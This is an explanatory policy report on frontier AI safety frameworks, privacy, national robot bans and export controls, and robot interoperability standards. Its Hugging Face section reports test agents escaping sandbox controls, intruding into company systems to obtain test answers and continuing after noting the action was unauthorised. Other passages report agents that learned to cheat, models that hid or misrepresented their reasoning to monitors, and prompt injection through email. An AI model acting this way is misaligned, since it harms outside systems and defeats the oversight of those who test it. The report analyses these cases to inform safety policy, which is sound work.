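An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's and xAI's definitions but not as "severe harm" under OpenAI's main framework. The definitions are more similar where law applies. Anthropic's figures closely match those in California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements.

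The thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. A model that can run such attacks but is available only to 50 vetted security firms would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Google DeepMind's, because few attackers could use it.

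Anterola and colleagues describe a case from April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 reached the "High" level in OpenAI's framework, so the company added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, because the company had dropped that category in February.

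The case is good evidence that the rules were inconsistent, but weaker evidence that the inconsistency was dangerous. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. But the argument depends only on the models being roughly equal. The bigger problem is that Anthropic was cautious anyway. According to the Future of Life Institute, the public had to wait until June for a successor with safeguards. The missing threshold left Anthropic free to be less cautious, and a common standard would matter more for a developer that made that choice.

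Testing is uneven too. The index's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, and that almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing relates to use inside the company, and it said outsiders had finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use.

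#### Promises to pause

The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic used to commit to pausing but now commits only to considering it, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' releases, provided it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain stronger than those companies'.

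This is roughly what the racing models predict, and Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic itself calls safety "a collective action problem". But a company that weakens a promise doesn't necessarily act less safely. It might drop a pledge because it intends to break it, or because it was never sure it could keep it.

No company earned an overall grade above C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic led with 2.66 and the French developer Mistral came last with 0.33. Mistral's score does not fit the expectation that strict regulation at home produces careful companies, although some of the EU's compliance deadlines had not yet passed when the experts graded it.

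The grades should be read with caution because the institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't verify it, so a developer that tests carefully but says little will score badly. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised.

### Incident counts

Recorded harm from AI has grown, as one might expect if developers' own rules were failing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, maintains a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the monitor holds about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 7,000.

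However, the monitor uses software to collect and sort news reports, so its total can rise because journalists take more interest in AI or because the OECD changes its methods. A fake video of a politician is much more likely to make the news than a loan application that an AI system wrongly rejected, and a near miss inside a company may never become public.

The count also doesn't measure the rate of harm. Records rose by about 70% between 2024 and 2025, but if use of AI doubled over the same period, records per use fell by about 15%. Many records concern fraud or faked content, where the offender would ignore any standard, though a rule for the company that makes the tool might still help.

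Better figures would require companies to report incidents under common definitions. The lack of a standard has a clear drawback here, because researchers can't tell whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous per use. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The Hugging Face incident

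In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, data and other software to pursue a task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did this to find answers to the test, and nobody had told them to. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted that the action was probably unauthorised and continued.

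Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Several of the causes were failures to use safeguards OpenAI already had. The company had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on the tests. It also left out protections that it uses in its products. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test, it found that using the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

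People missed warnings as well. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Other causes have no ready fix. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which may have taught them to look for ways around tasks they couldn't complete. They also rarely gave up, even on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely in such situations, but describes this work as ongoing.

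In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic had set up its test environments incorrectly, according to the World Internet Conference. Similar accidents at three leading developers point to a weakness in the industry's usual practice, not just carelessness at one company.

#### A rule that did lead to a pause

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and the company paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. In September,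 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" classification and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

So a voluntary rule can bind a company even when following it is expensive. The pause came only a month after the index had criticised OpenAI for weakening its commitments. But this is a single case, and an embarrassing breach had already given OpenAI reason to slow down. The company also remained free to change the rule, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it began to do so that month. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to make its models more capable.

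### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

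OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for more security work.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a news story but isn't a survey, and employees who talk to a journalist about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. But they know things about these models that outsiders don't, and neither company denied in its response that the problem exists.

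Anthropic's answer also points to a gap in the rules, because its compliance framework mainly covers models that it releases outside the company. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Such a rule could even increase the risk if it encouraged companies to keep their most dangerous models in internal use, where they would face fewer checks.

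### Would a standard have prevented the harm?

These cases show that a lack of standards makes AI riskier only if a standard would have changed the outcome. That depends on whether one already existed and whether anyone knew how to prevent the problem.

| Problem | Did a standard exist? | Did anyone know how to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with different cyber thresholds | No common one | Partly: they could share a test, but experts don't agree on how much capability is too much |
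| OpenAI's monitoring not running during tests | Only general security standards | Yes |
| Staff not acting on warnings | Yes, for handling security incidents | Yes |
| Agents that had learned to cheat | No | Only in part |
| Internal models that staff doubt anyone can control | No | Not yet |

The lack of monitoring is the best evidence for the claim. OpenAI already had the tool and estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Still, a rule requiring monitoring during tests would have had a good chance of preventing the intrusion. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its more capable models, but it doesn't bind competitors.

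The ignored warnings fit the claim less well. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, already covers monitoring, network separation and incident handling. OpenAI's staff received an alert but misjudged it. A more specific standard might have set out when to stop a test, but the evidence from workplace inspections suggests that someone would also have had to check that staff followed it.

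The lack of a standard explains much less about agents that learn to cheat and models that nobody can reliably control, because a standard could not have required a method that researchers hadn't found. In an earlier policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic admitted that for some dangerous capabilities the right threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk but concluded that the evidence was too thin.

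#### Standards and unsolved science

A standard cannot require developers to solve open scientific problems. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably honest, a clause requiring honesty will produce only paperwork. But a standard doesn't have to prescribe a method. Since 1938, US law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, without telling them how to make it safe. A standard for frontier models could likewise require developers to disclose what they find, let outsiders test their models, and halt when they cannot show that a model is safe.

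Disclosure and outside testing are possible now. If OpenAI had had to report the behaviour its team noticed in May, people with no stake in finishing the tests would have known about it weeks before the breach.

A halt rule is harder to write because it needs a test that a dangerous model would fail. Drug regulators know roughly what to measure in a trial. Hacking ability is also fairly easy to measure, since a model either breaks into the target or doesn't. This helps explain why OpenAI's threshold could lead to a pause. No comparable test shows that a model will stay under human control. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, and such a model might pass a test it should fail.

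A strict rule could require developers to show convincing evidence that a model is safe before taking it any further. This would guard against weak tests, but it could stop frontier development for years. Whether such a delay is justified depends mostly on how likely a disaster is, and people disagree about that.

A pause that binds only one company would also give its rivals the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a possible pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that each would expect well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Governments and developers could agree on a standard that settles those points even before anyone knows how to make the models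 safe.

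## How does a lack of standards threaten privacy and state interests?

Developers of frontier models largely write their own safety rules, but on privacy in Europe they must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Although data protection law sets duties for AI developers, there is no agreed way to test whether a model or robot meets them. In Europe, this lack of agreed tests is therefore a more convincing reason to think AI threatens privacy than a lack of regulation.

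Governments make a similar claim about their own interests. The United States and China both acted on such concerns in 2026, but mostly through bans and export controls rather than standards.

### Three ways AI exposes personal data

#### Models that reproduce their training data

A language model learns by predicting text, and can memorise and repeat some passages. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data. Of the outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

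Newer models still memorise text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but the wide gap suggests that developers can do a lot to limit the problem.

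Models memorise text more readily the more often it appears in the training data, so a famous novel is close to the worst case. They are much less likely to reproduce a letter posted online once. The risk for a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages is somewhere in between.

#### Agents that read mail and files

An AI agent with access to an inbox can mistake text in an email for an instruction from its owner. The agent receives both the owner's request and the emails as text, and nothing reliably separates the two. If a stranger's email includes a hidden request for the owner's latest bank statement, the agent may send it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

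In August 2025, Anthropic reported testing its browser agent against 123 such attacks. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. By November it had cut the rate to about 1% for a newer model. But if one attempt in a hundred worked, an attacker who wrote to 10,000 people would still succeed against about 100 of them.

The weakness also affects products already in use. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Limits on what an agent may access would reduce the damage when an attack succeeds.

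#### Robots with cameras and microphones

Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can carry its sensors from room to room. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that such robots could monitor people's behaviour and feed the recordings into future training without those people's consent.

In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. In a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, they found that the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes of data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The data included the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which services were switched on. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the servers in China.

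Both documents describe the robot as a surveillance system, which the recording does not fully support. The G1 has cameras, microphones and software for streaming video to the cloud, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent any audio or video to the outside servers. The documents also put the traffic with the main server at about 1,030 kilobits per second, without explaining why this is more than 8,000 times the roughly 0.12 kilobits per second that the reports alone would average. The higher figure may be a brief peak, or the robot may have been exchanging other data. A longer recording could settle the question.

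Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the paper recommends defences based on a tool the company developed. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rate the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. If that is right, buyers have at least as much reason to worry about other makers' robots.

### What privacy law and standards already require

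The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people what it collects, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the G1's reports may break the first two of these requirements. This is plausible in a home, where a record of the robot's movements could show when someone is in. It is less plausible in an empty test hall, because the GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, and the temperature of a knee joint doesn't identify anyone.

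It is harder to decide whether a trained language model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that this depends on the model, and that a developer can treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant. But the board did not set a standard test with a pass mark, so one developer might try 1,000 queries and another 10 million, and both could report that they had found nothing.

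Deleting personal data from an AI model is difficult because of an unsolved scientific problem, not a missing standard. When people ask a company to erase their data, it can remove the data from a database. Removing what a model has learned from that data may require retraining the model, since methods that use less computation don't reliably erase everything.

The rules also work poorly when a robot records bystanders. The owner of a home robot can accept the maker's terms, but a visiting plumber has never seen them. The GDPR does not apply to purely household activity, so the plumber may have no claim against the owner, although the law still binds a maker that receives the recording. Perlo and colleagues find gaps in American, British and European rules, and argue that current robot regulations suit machines that have little autonomy and do not keep learning.

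ISO/IEC 27701, the main privacy standard, sets requirements for a system to manage personal data, including who is responsible, what records to keep and how to answer people's requests. The first edition, from 2019, extended the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but since the 2025 edition a company can adopt it separately. Following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the GDPR. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to organisations, not products, so a certified maker could still sell a robot that sends out more data than its buyers expect.

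ISO/IEC 27091, still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on privacy risks throughout an AI system's life, including the risk that a model leaks its training data. This guidance helps careful developers, but buyers can't use it to compare products.

A useful test for robots would be fairly simple. A laboratory could run a robot in a furnished room for a week, record everything it sends and compare the recording with the maker's published list. The maker would have to give the laboratory a way to read encrypted traffic. Engineers already know how to do all this, so the lack of such a test is a better example of a harmful gap in standards than the lack of a reliable way to make a model forget.

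#### The US investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, does much of the federal government's work on privacy. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that each demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

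In an earlier inquiry, the FTC asked seven chatbot companies what personal information they collect, how long they keep it and how users can delete it, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

The investigation shows how a regulator works without a detailed standard, though a demand for documents is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A company deceives its customers if, for example, it promises to delete their chats and then keeps them. The rule against deception is weaker when a company promises less, and the developers' own safety frameworks have the same weakness.

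A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This could cover an agent that leaks its users' mail, even if the maker promised nothing. But the maker can't tell in advance how much protection would be enough, and the test leaves officials a lot of discretion. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. A published standard for agents would help users and make it harder for an agency to single out a company it dislikes.

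### What states want to protect

"State interests" can mean several things, and a standard may help with only some of them. Suppose a port city buys 200 delivery robots from a foreign company.

- **National security:** a foreign intelligence service could use the robots to watch the naval base, or switch them off in a crisis.
- **Control of data:** video and maps of the city could end up on servers where another country's law applies.
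- **Industrial position:** the order gives the foreign company income and experience that a domestic one might have had.
- **Public order:** the robots could block an ambulance, or repeat messages that the government considers false or forbidden.

A cybersecurity standard would reduce the risk that someone hijacks the robots, and a rule on where the company stores its data would help with control of data. But a security standard can protect the country's industrial position only by keeping good products out, because a secure foreign robot harms a domestic competitor as much as an insecure one does.

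#### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced advanced robots to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models of listed equipment can't get it. According to the agency's fact sheet, it must follow national security officials' decisions on what belongs on the list (FCC, 2026).

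The FCC notice *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) describes three risks of foreign-produced robots: foreign intelligence services could use their data to watch Americans, attackers could take control of them, and dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy.

The ban applies to mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. It excludes fixed industrial robots, according to CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters* (2026). Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) reports further conditions, including a weight above 1.9 kg and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. The Unitree robot's regular reports would need less than a thousandth of that connection speed.

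The FCC's rule applies to robots based on where they are made, regardless of which company makes them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The rule names no country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes it as widely understood to target China. If privacy were the only concern, the rule would ban the wrong robot, because a new German robot that never sends data outside the building needs an exemption, while an American-made robot that streams video to a server abroad doesn't.

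There is a serious argument for such a rule. A laboratory can test a robot's current software, but the maker can later replace it with an update. No test can show that a foreign supplier will still deliver spare parts during a war. If officials think a foreign government could force a company to misuse its robots, a security certificate won't reassure them.

Under the ban, companies can keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised, and these can receive updates until at least January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Owners need those updates to fix security flaws, but a hostile maker could use them to add new ones. The ban also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. The House of Representatives passed a separate provision that would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids produced by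 foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

Exemptions come from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the first went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna in September, so officials can assess individual products. They also ask applicants about their current or planned manufacturing in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis. A plan to manufacture there doesn't make a mower's software safer. It could make supplies more secure, but it also serves industrial policy.

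Companies' reactions suggest that the ban's economic effect is large. MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, surveyed 14 companies in August. Le Fil Robotique reports that 43% expected the ban to help them, 43% expected it to harm them and the rest expected no effect. Companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to welcome it, while those that relied on foreign suppliers tended to oppose it. The sample is too small for reliable percentages, but the pattern is what one would expect from a trade restriction.

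#### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of export controls. The catalogue has one part for prohibited exports and a longer part for restricted ones, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The same would apply to AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

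The ban on exporting models trained on sensitive data has a technical basis, because models memorise some of their training data. Someone who obtained such a model could try to extract state secrets from it, as researchers extracted phone numbers from ChatGPT. However, those researchers used only queries, and the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other Chinese data laws may cover the risk of extraction through queries, but the export controls would do little about it.

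The interface exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. A foreign customer who pays for access gives a Chinese company income without learning how to build a rival model. The draft also covers solar technology and biomedicine, which have little to do with leaks from AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, while AsiaOne presents it as part of the competition with Washington. Both could be accurate, since China revises the catalogue regularly but can choose what to add.

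The American ban and the Chinese draft are regulations about who may sell what to whom, not standards, and a company can't satisfy them by making a better product. They show that governments see a threat, but not that a lack of standards caused it.

#### Standards for public order

China also uses standards to carry out policy. Its national standards are mandatory if they have the prefix GB and recommended if they have GB/T. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect in September 2025 and specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. It requires a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service provider.

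Other Chinese documents set pass marks for chatbot answers. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services, most of which later went into a recommended national standard. A company has to test at least 1,000 answers and find at least 90% of them acceptable. It also needs a list of questions the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. Companies must test for risks including discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first category listed is content that violates "core socialist values".

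A standard can set precise numbers for a property that depends entirely on political judgement. Despite its precision, the 90% threshold is less objective than a limit on boiler pressure, because an official has to decide what counts as acceptable. Such a standard can protect the government's interest in public order while reducing the safety of a user who wants honest information about a protest or an epidemic.

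TC260 is still adding to these documents. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) describes a draft method for grading the security of AI applications, which TC260 published in July 2026. China has no general AI law and has not published an official draft of one, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Standards therefore contain much of the detail that a law might otherwise provide.

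Russia makes a somewhat different argument. In December 2020 its economy ministry and its standards agency, Rosstandart, approved a programme of about 217 AI standards for 2021–24. The programme presented standards mainly as a way to remove technical barriers to using AI and ensure that systems are safe enough to trust. The argument is that better standards would bring AI into hospitals and vehicles sooner, not that AI development is riskier without them.

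### Security standards as trade barriers

A government that wants to protect its own companies can write a security standard that only they can easily meet. China tried something like this in 2003, when it announced that Wi-Fi devices would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign makers could get the necessary encryption technology only by working with a small group of Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. The United States objected, and China suspended the requirement in April 2004, before it took effect.

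WAPI responded to a real security problem, since researchers had broken the usual Wi-Fi encryption in 2001. Critics objected to WAPI as the solution. An international standard with stronger encryption appeared in 2004, and device makers could use it without handing their designs to a rival.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules aim to separate these cases. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a technical regulation must not discriminate against foreign products or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as national security. Governments should base their regulations on international standards where these exist and would work, and must notify other members of significant new rules that depart from them. A code of good practice sets similar rules for bodies that write voluntary standards.

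These rules give international standards a value separate from their technical quality. If ISO published a good test for what data a robot sends out, a country that wanted a different test would have to justify it. Without an ISO test, each country can write its own and plausibly say that no suitable international standard existed.

The rules are weaker when a government invokes security directly. The main WTO treaty on trade in goods lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the American use of this exception for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions, and appealed to a body that had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019. If a country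 challenged the robot ban and won, a similar appeal could keep the ruling from taking effect.

Separate rules also cost small companies more per robot. Suppose an American version of a robot, with its own testing and data storage, costs its maker €1 million a year. That adds €200 per robot for a company that sells 5,000 a year there, and €2,000 for a company that sells 500. The small company may leave the market even if its robots are safer, which gives buyers less choice. Makers in one market are also less likely to learn from an accident in the other, because the machines are different.

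The split is also reaching conformity assessment. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, reported in August that China's compulsory certification bodies had stopped using certifiers in the United States for follow-up factory inspections. Even when two countries have the same requirements, a manufacturer needs two inspections if neither country accepts the other's inspections.

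Defenders of national rules reply that a common standard is useful only to the extent that it is trusted. This argument is reasonable for robots near a naval base but much less convincing for a lawn mower. The American ban initially covered both and relied on exemptions to separate them. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that robots and power inverters were the third and fourth product categories that the FCC had restricted by place of production in eight months, after drones and routers. It would be better to test most products against a common standard and reserve bans for uses where officials can explain why no test would be enough.

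### When the state wants the data

Protecting privacy also serves the state's interests when the danger is a foreign government, but the two conflict when a government wants the data for itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that Chinese law may give the state access to what a robot sends to servers in China. The EU's highest court raised a similar objection to the United States in 2020, when it struck down an agreement on data transfers because American surveillance law didn't adequately protect Europeans. A rule that data must stay in the country makes it harder for foreign agencies to get but may make it easier for domestic ones.

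China's labelling rules contain a small example of this conflict. A user may ask for AI-generated content without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The record helps the police trace satirists as well as fake videos.

Safety monitoring puts users' privacy at risk in any country. A company can't detect that someone is using its model to plan an attack unless it examines conversations, and it can't investigate an incident if it has already deleted the logs. But the longer it keeps the logs, the more there is for a thief to steal or a government to demand. A standard could at least set how long companies keep logs, who may read them and what legal order an agency needs to get them, instead of leaving each company to decide for itself.

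For robots, part of the conflict disappears if the data never leaves the machine. Le Fil Robotique reports an argument that the American ban will push makers towards smaller AI models that run on the robot or at the customer's site, but it gives no figures to show this is happening. There would then be no central archive of video from people's homes for the maker or a government to search. Investigators would still need evidence after an accident, so a standard could require the robot to record continuously, save the last few minutes if it detects a collision, and overwrite everything else.

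## Why do some say standards should focus on interoperability in robotics?

Companies that use many mobile robots often buy them from several makers, and robots from different makers often can't share a control system. *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems*, from the German logistics research institute Fraunhofer IML, reports that users had long been dissatisfied with this, especially in the car industry. Some people in robotics therefore want standards work to put interoperability first.

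Those who say standards should focus on interoperability include Tom Ryden, the executive director of MassRobotics, and the German industry associations VDA, which represents car makers and their suppliers, and VDMA, which represents machinery makers. Robotics entrepreneurs Andrew Singletary and Daniel Theobald propose that all mobile robots share data on their location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks.

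None of the advocates of interoperability argues for it alone, so the disagreement is about priorities. TechNewsWorld's *Robotics framework aims to prevent conflicts in shared spaces* reports that Singletary and Theobald's framework is meant to complement safety standards. The MassRobotics working group left safety out of its standard because other bodies already covered it, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. The American trade association A3 has worked on both. It announced the new interoperability standard, ISO 21423, soon after completing the series of safety standards for industrial mobile robots described in Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

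### The case for common interfaces

Some argue that interfaces are ready to standardise. VDA and VDMA publish VDA 5050, which defines the messages between mobile robots and a fleet manager and includes a machine-readable template for each one, so a computer can check whether a message is valid. No comparable check can establish that a robot's vision model will recognise every child. The standard's engineers have also had time to learn from mistakes. In VDA (2026), Andreas Scherb of VDMA describes version 3.0 as the result of seven years of work.

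Common interfaces also save work. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical factory with 50 to 200 mobile robots of four to eight types, often from different makers. Suppose a market has 6 robot types and 4 control systems. Connecting every robot type to every control system takes 6 × 4 = 24 custom links. With a shared format, each product needs one adapter, for a total of 6 + 4 = 10. Adding a seventh robot type would then take one more adapter instead of four more custom links.

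The saving arises across the market rather than within a single factory. A factory that connects 6 robot types to one control system needs 6 custom links or 7 adapters, so it would gain nothing if it had to pay for all the adapters. But a robot maker can write an adapter once and use it at every customer's site. Incompatible new versions of the format reduce the saving a little. If all four control systems had to support two versions, the total would rise from 10 adapters to 14, still far below the 24 custom links.

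Buyers care about these costs because they can lock a company in to one supplier. Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots from one maker and needs 10 more. A rival's robots cost €5,000 less each, but connecting all 10 to the warehouse's control system would cost €80,000 in total. Buying from the rival would save €50,000 on the robots but cost €30,000 more overall. If a shared format cut the connection cost to €20,000, buying from the rival would save €30,000 overall.

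The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which leads the technical development of VDA 5050, says that users adopt the standard to avoid this kind of lock-in and that robot makers adopt it to reach more customers. A company that already dominates the market probably has less incentive to adopt it, since the cost of switching protects its sales.

A shared format also makes it easier to see what robots are doing. Under VDA 5050, robots use common names for many errors and rank each error at one of four levels. An operator can then count, for example, how often each maker's robots lose track of their position. Without common names, one maker's "navigation fault" might be another's "path warning", and neither the operator nor someone investigating an accident could compare them.

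### How a robot and a fleet manager exchange messages

ISO published ISO 21423 on 14 October 2026. According to ISO (2026), it sets requirements for communication among industrial mobile robots, fleet managers and other equipment in the same workplace, such as lifts, automated doors, alarm systems and business software. In *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets*, O'Shei (2026) describes the shared data as position, speed, operating condition and availability for tasks.

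ISO sells the full text, and its public summary doesn't list the individual messages. VDA 5050 is free and covers the same link between robot and fleet manager, so it is a better source for a worked example, although the messages in ISO 21423 may differ. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out version 3.0. When a fleet manager sends a robot to fetch a pallet, the exchange works like this:

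1. **Connection.** The robot connects to a broker, a server that passes messages to the systems that have subscribed to them. It announces that it is online and leaves a message for the broker to send if the connection breaks.
2. **Identity.** Every message includes the robot's maker, its serial number, the time and the version of the protocol. The robot also sends a factsheet with its dimensions, the loads it can carry and the functions it supports.
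3. **Position and status.** The robot reports its coordinates on a named map, its battery charge, its load and any errors. It sends a new report whenever something important changes, and at least every 30 seconds.
4. **Task.** The fleet manager sends an order, which lists the points the robot should pass, the paths between them and actions such as picking up the pallet. The first part of the route, called the base, is released for driving. The rest, called the horizon, is provisional.
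5. **Progress.** The robot removes each point from its list as it passes, and reports each action as waiting, running, finished or failed. The fleet manager releases more of the route as the robot advances.

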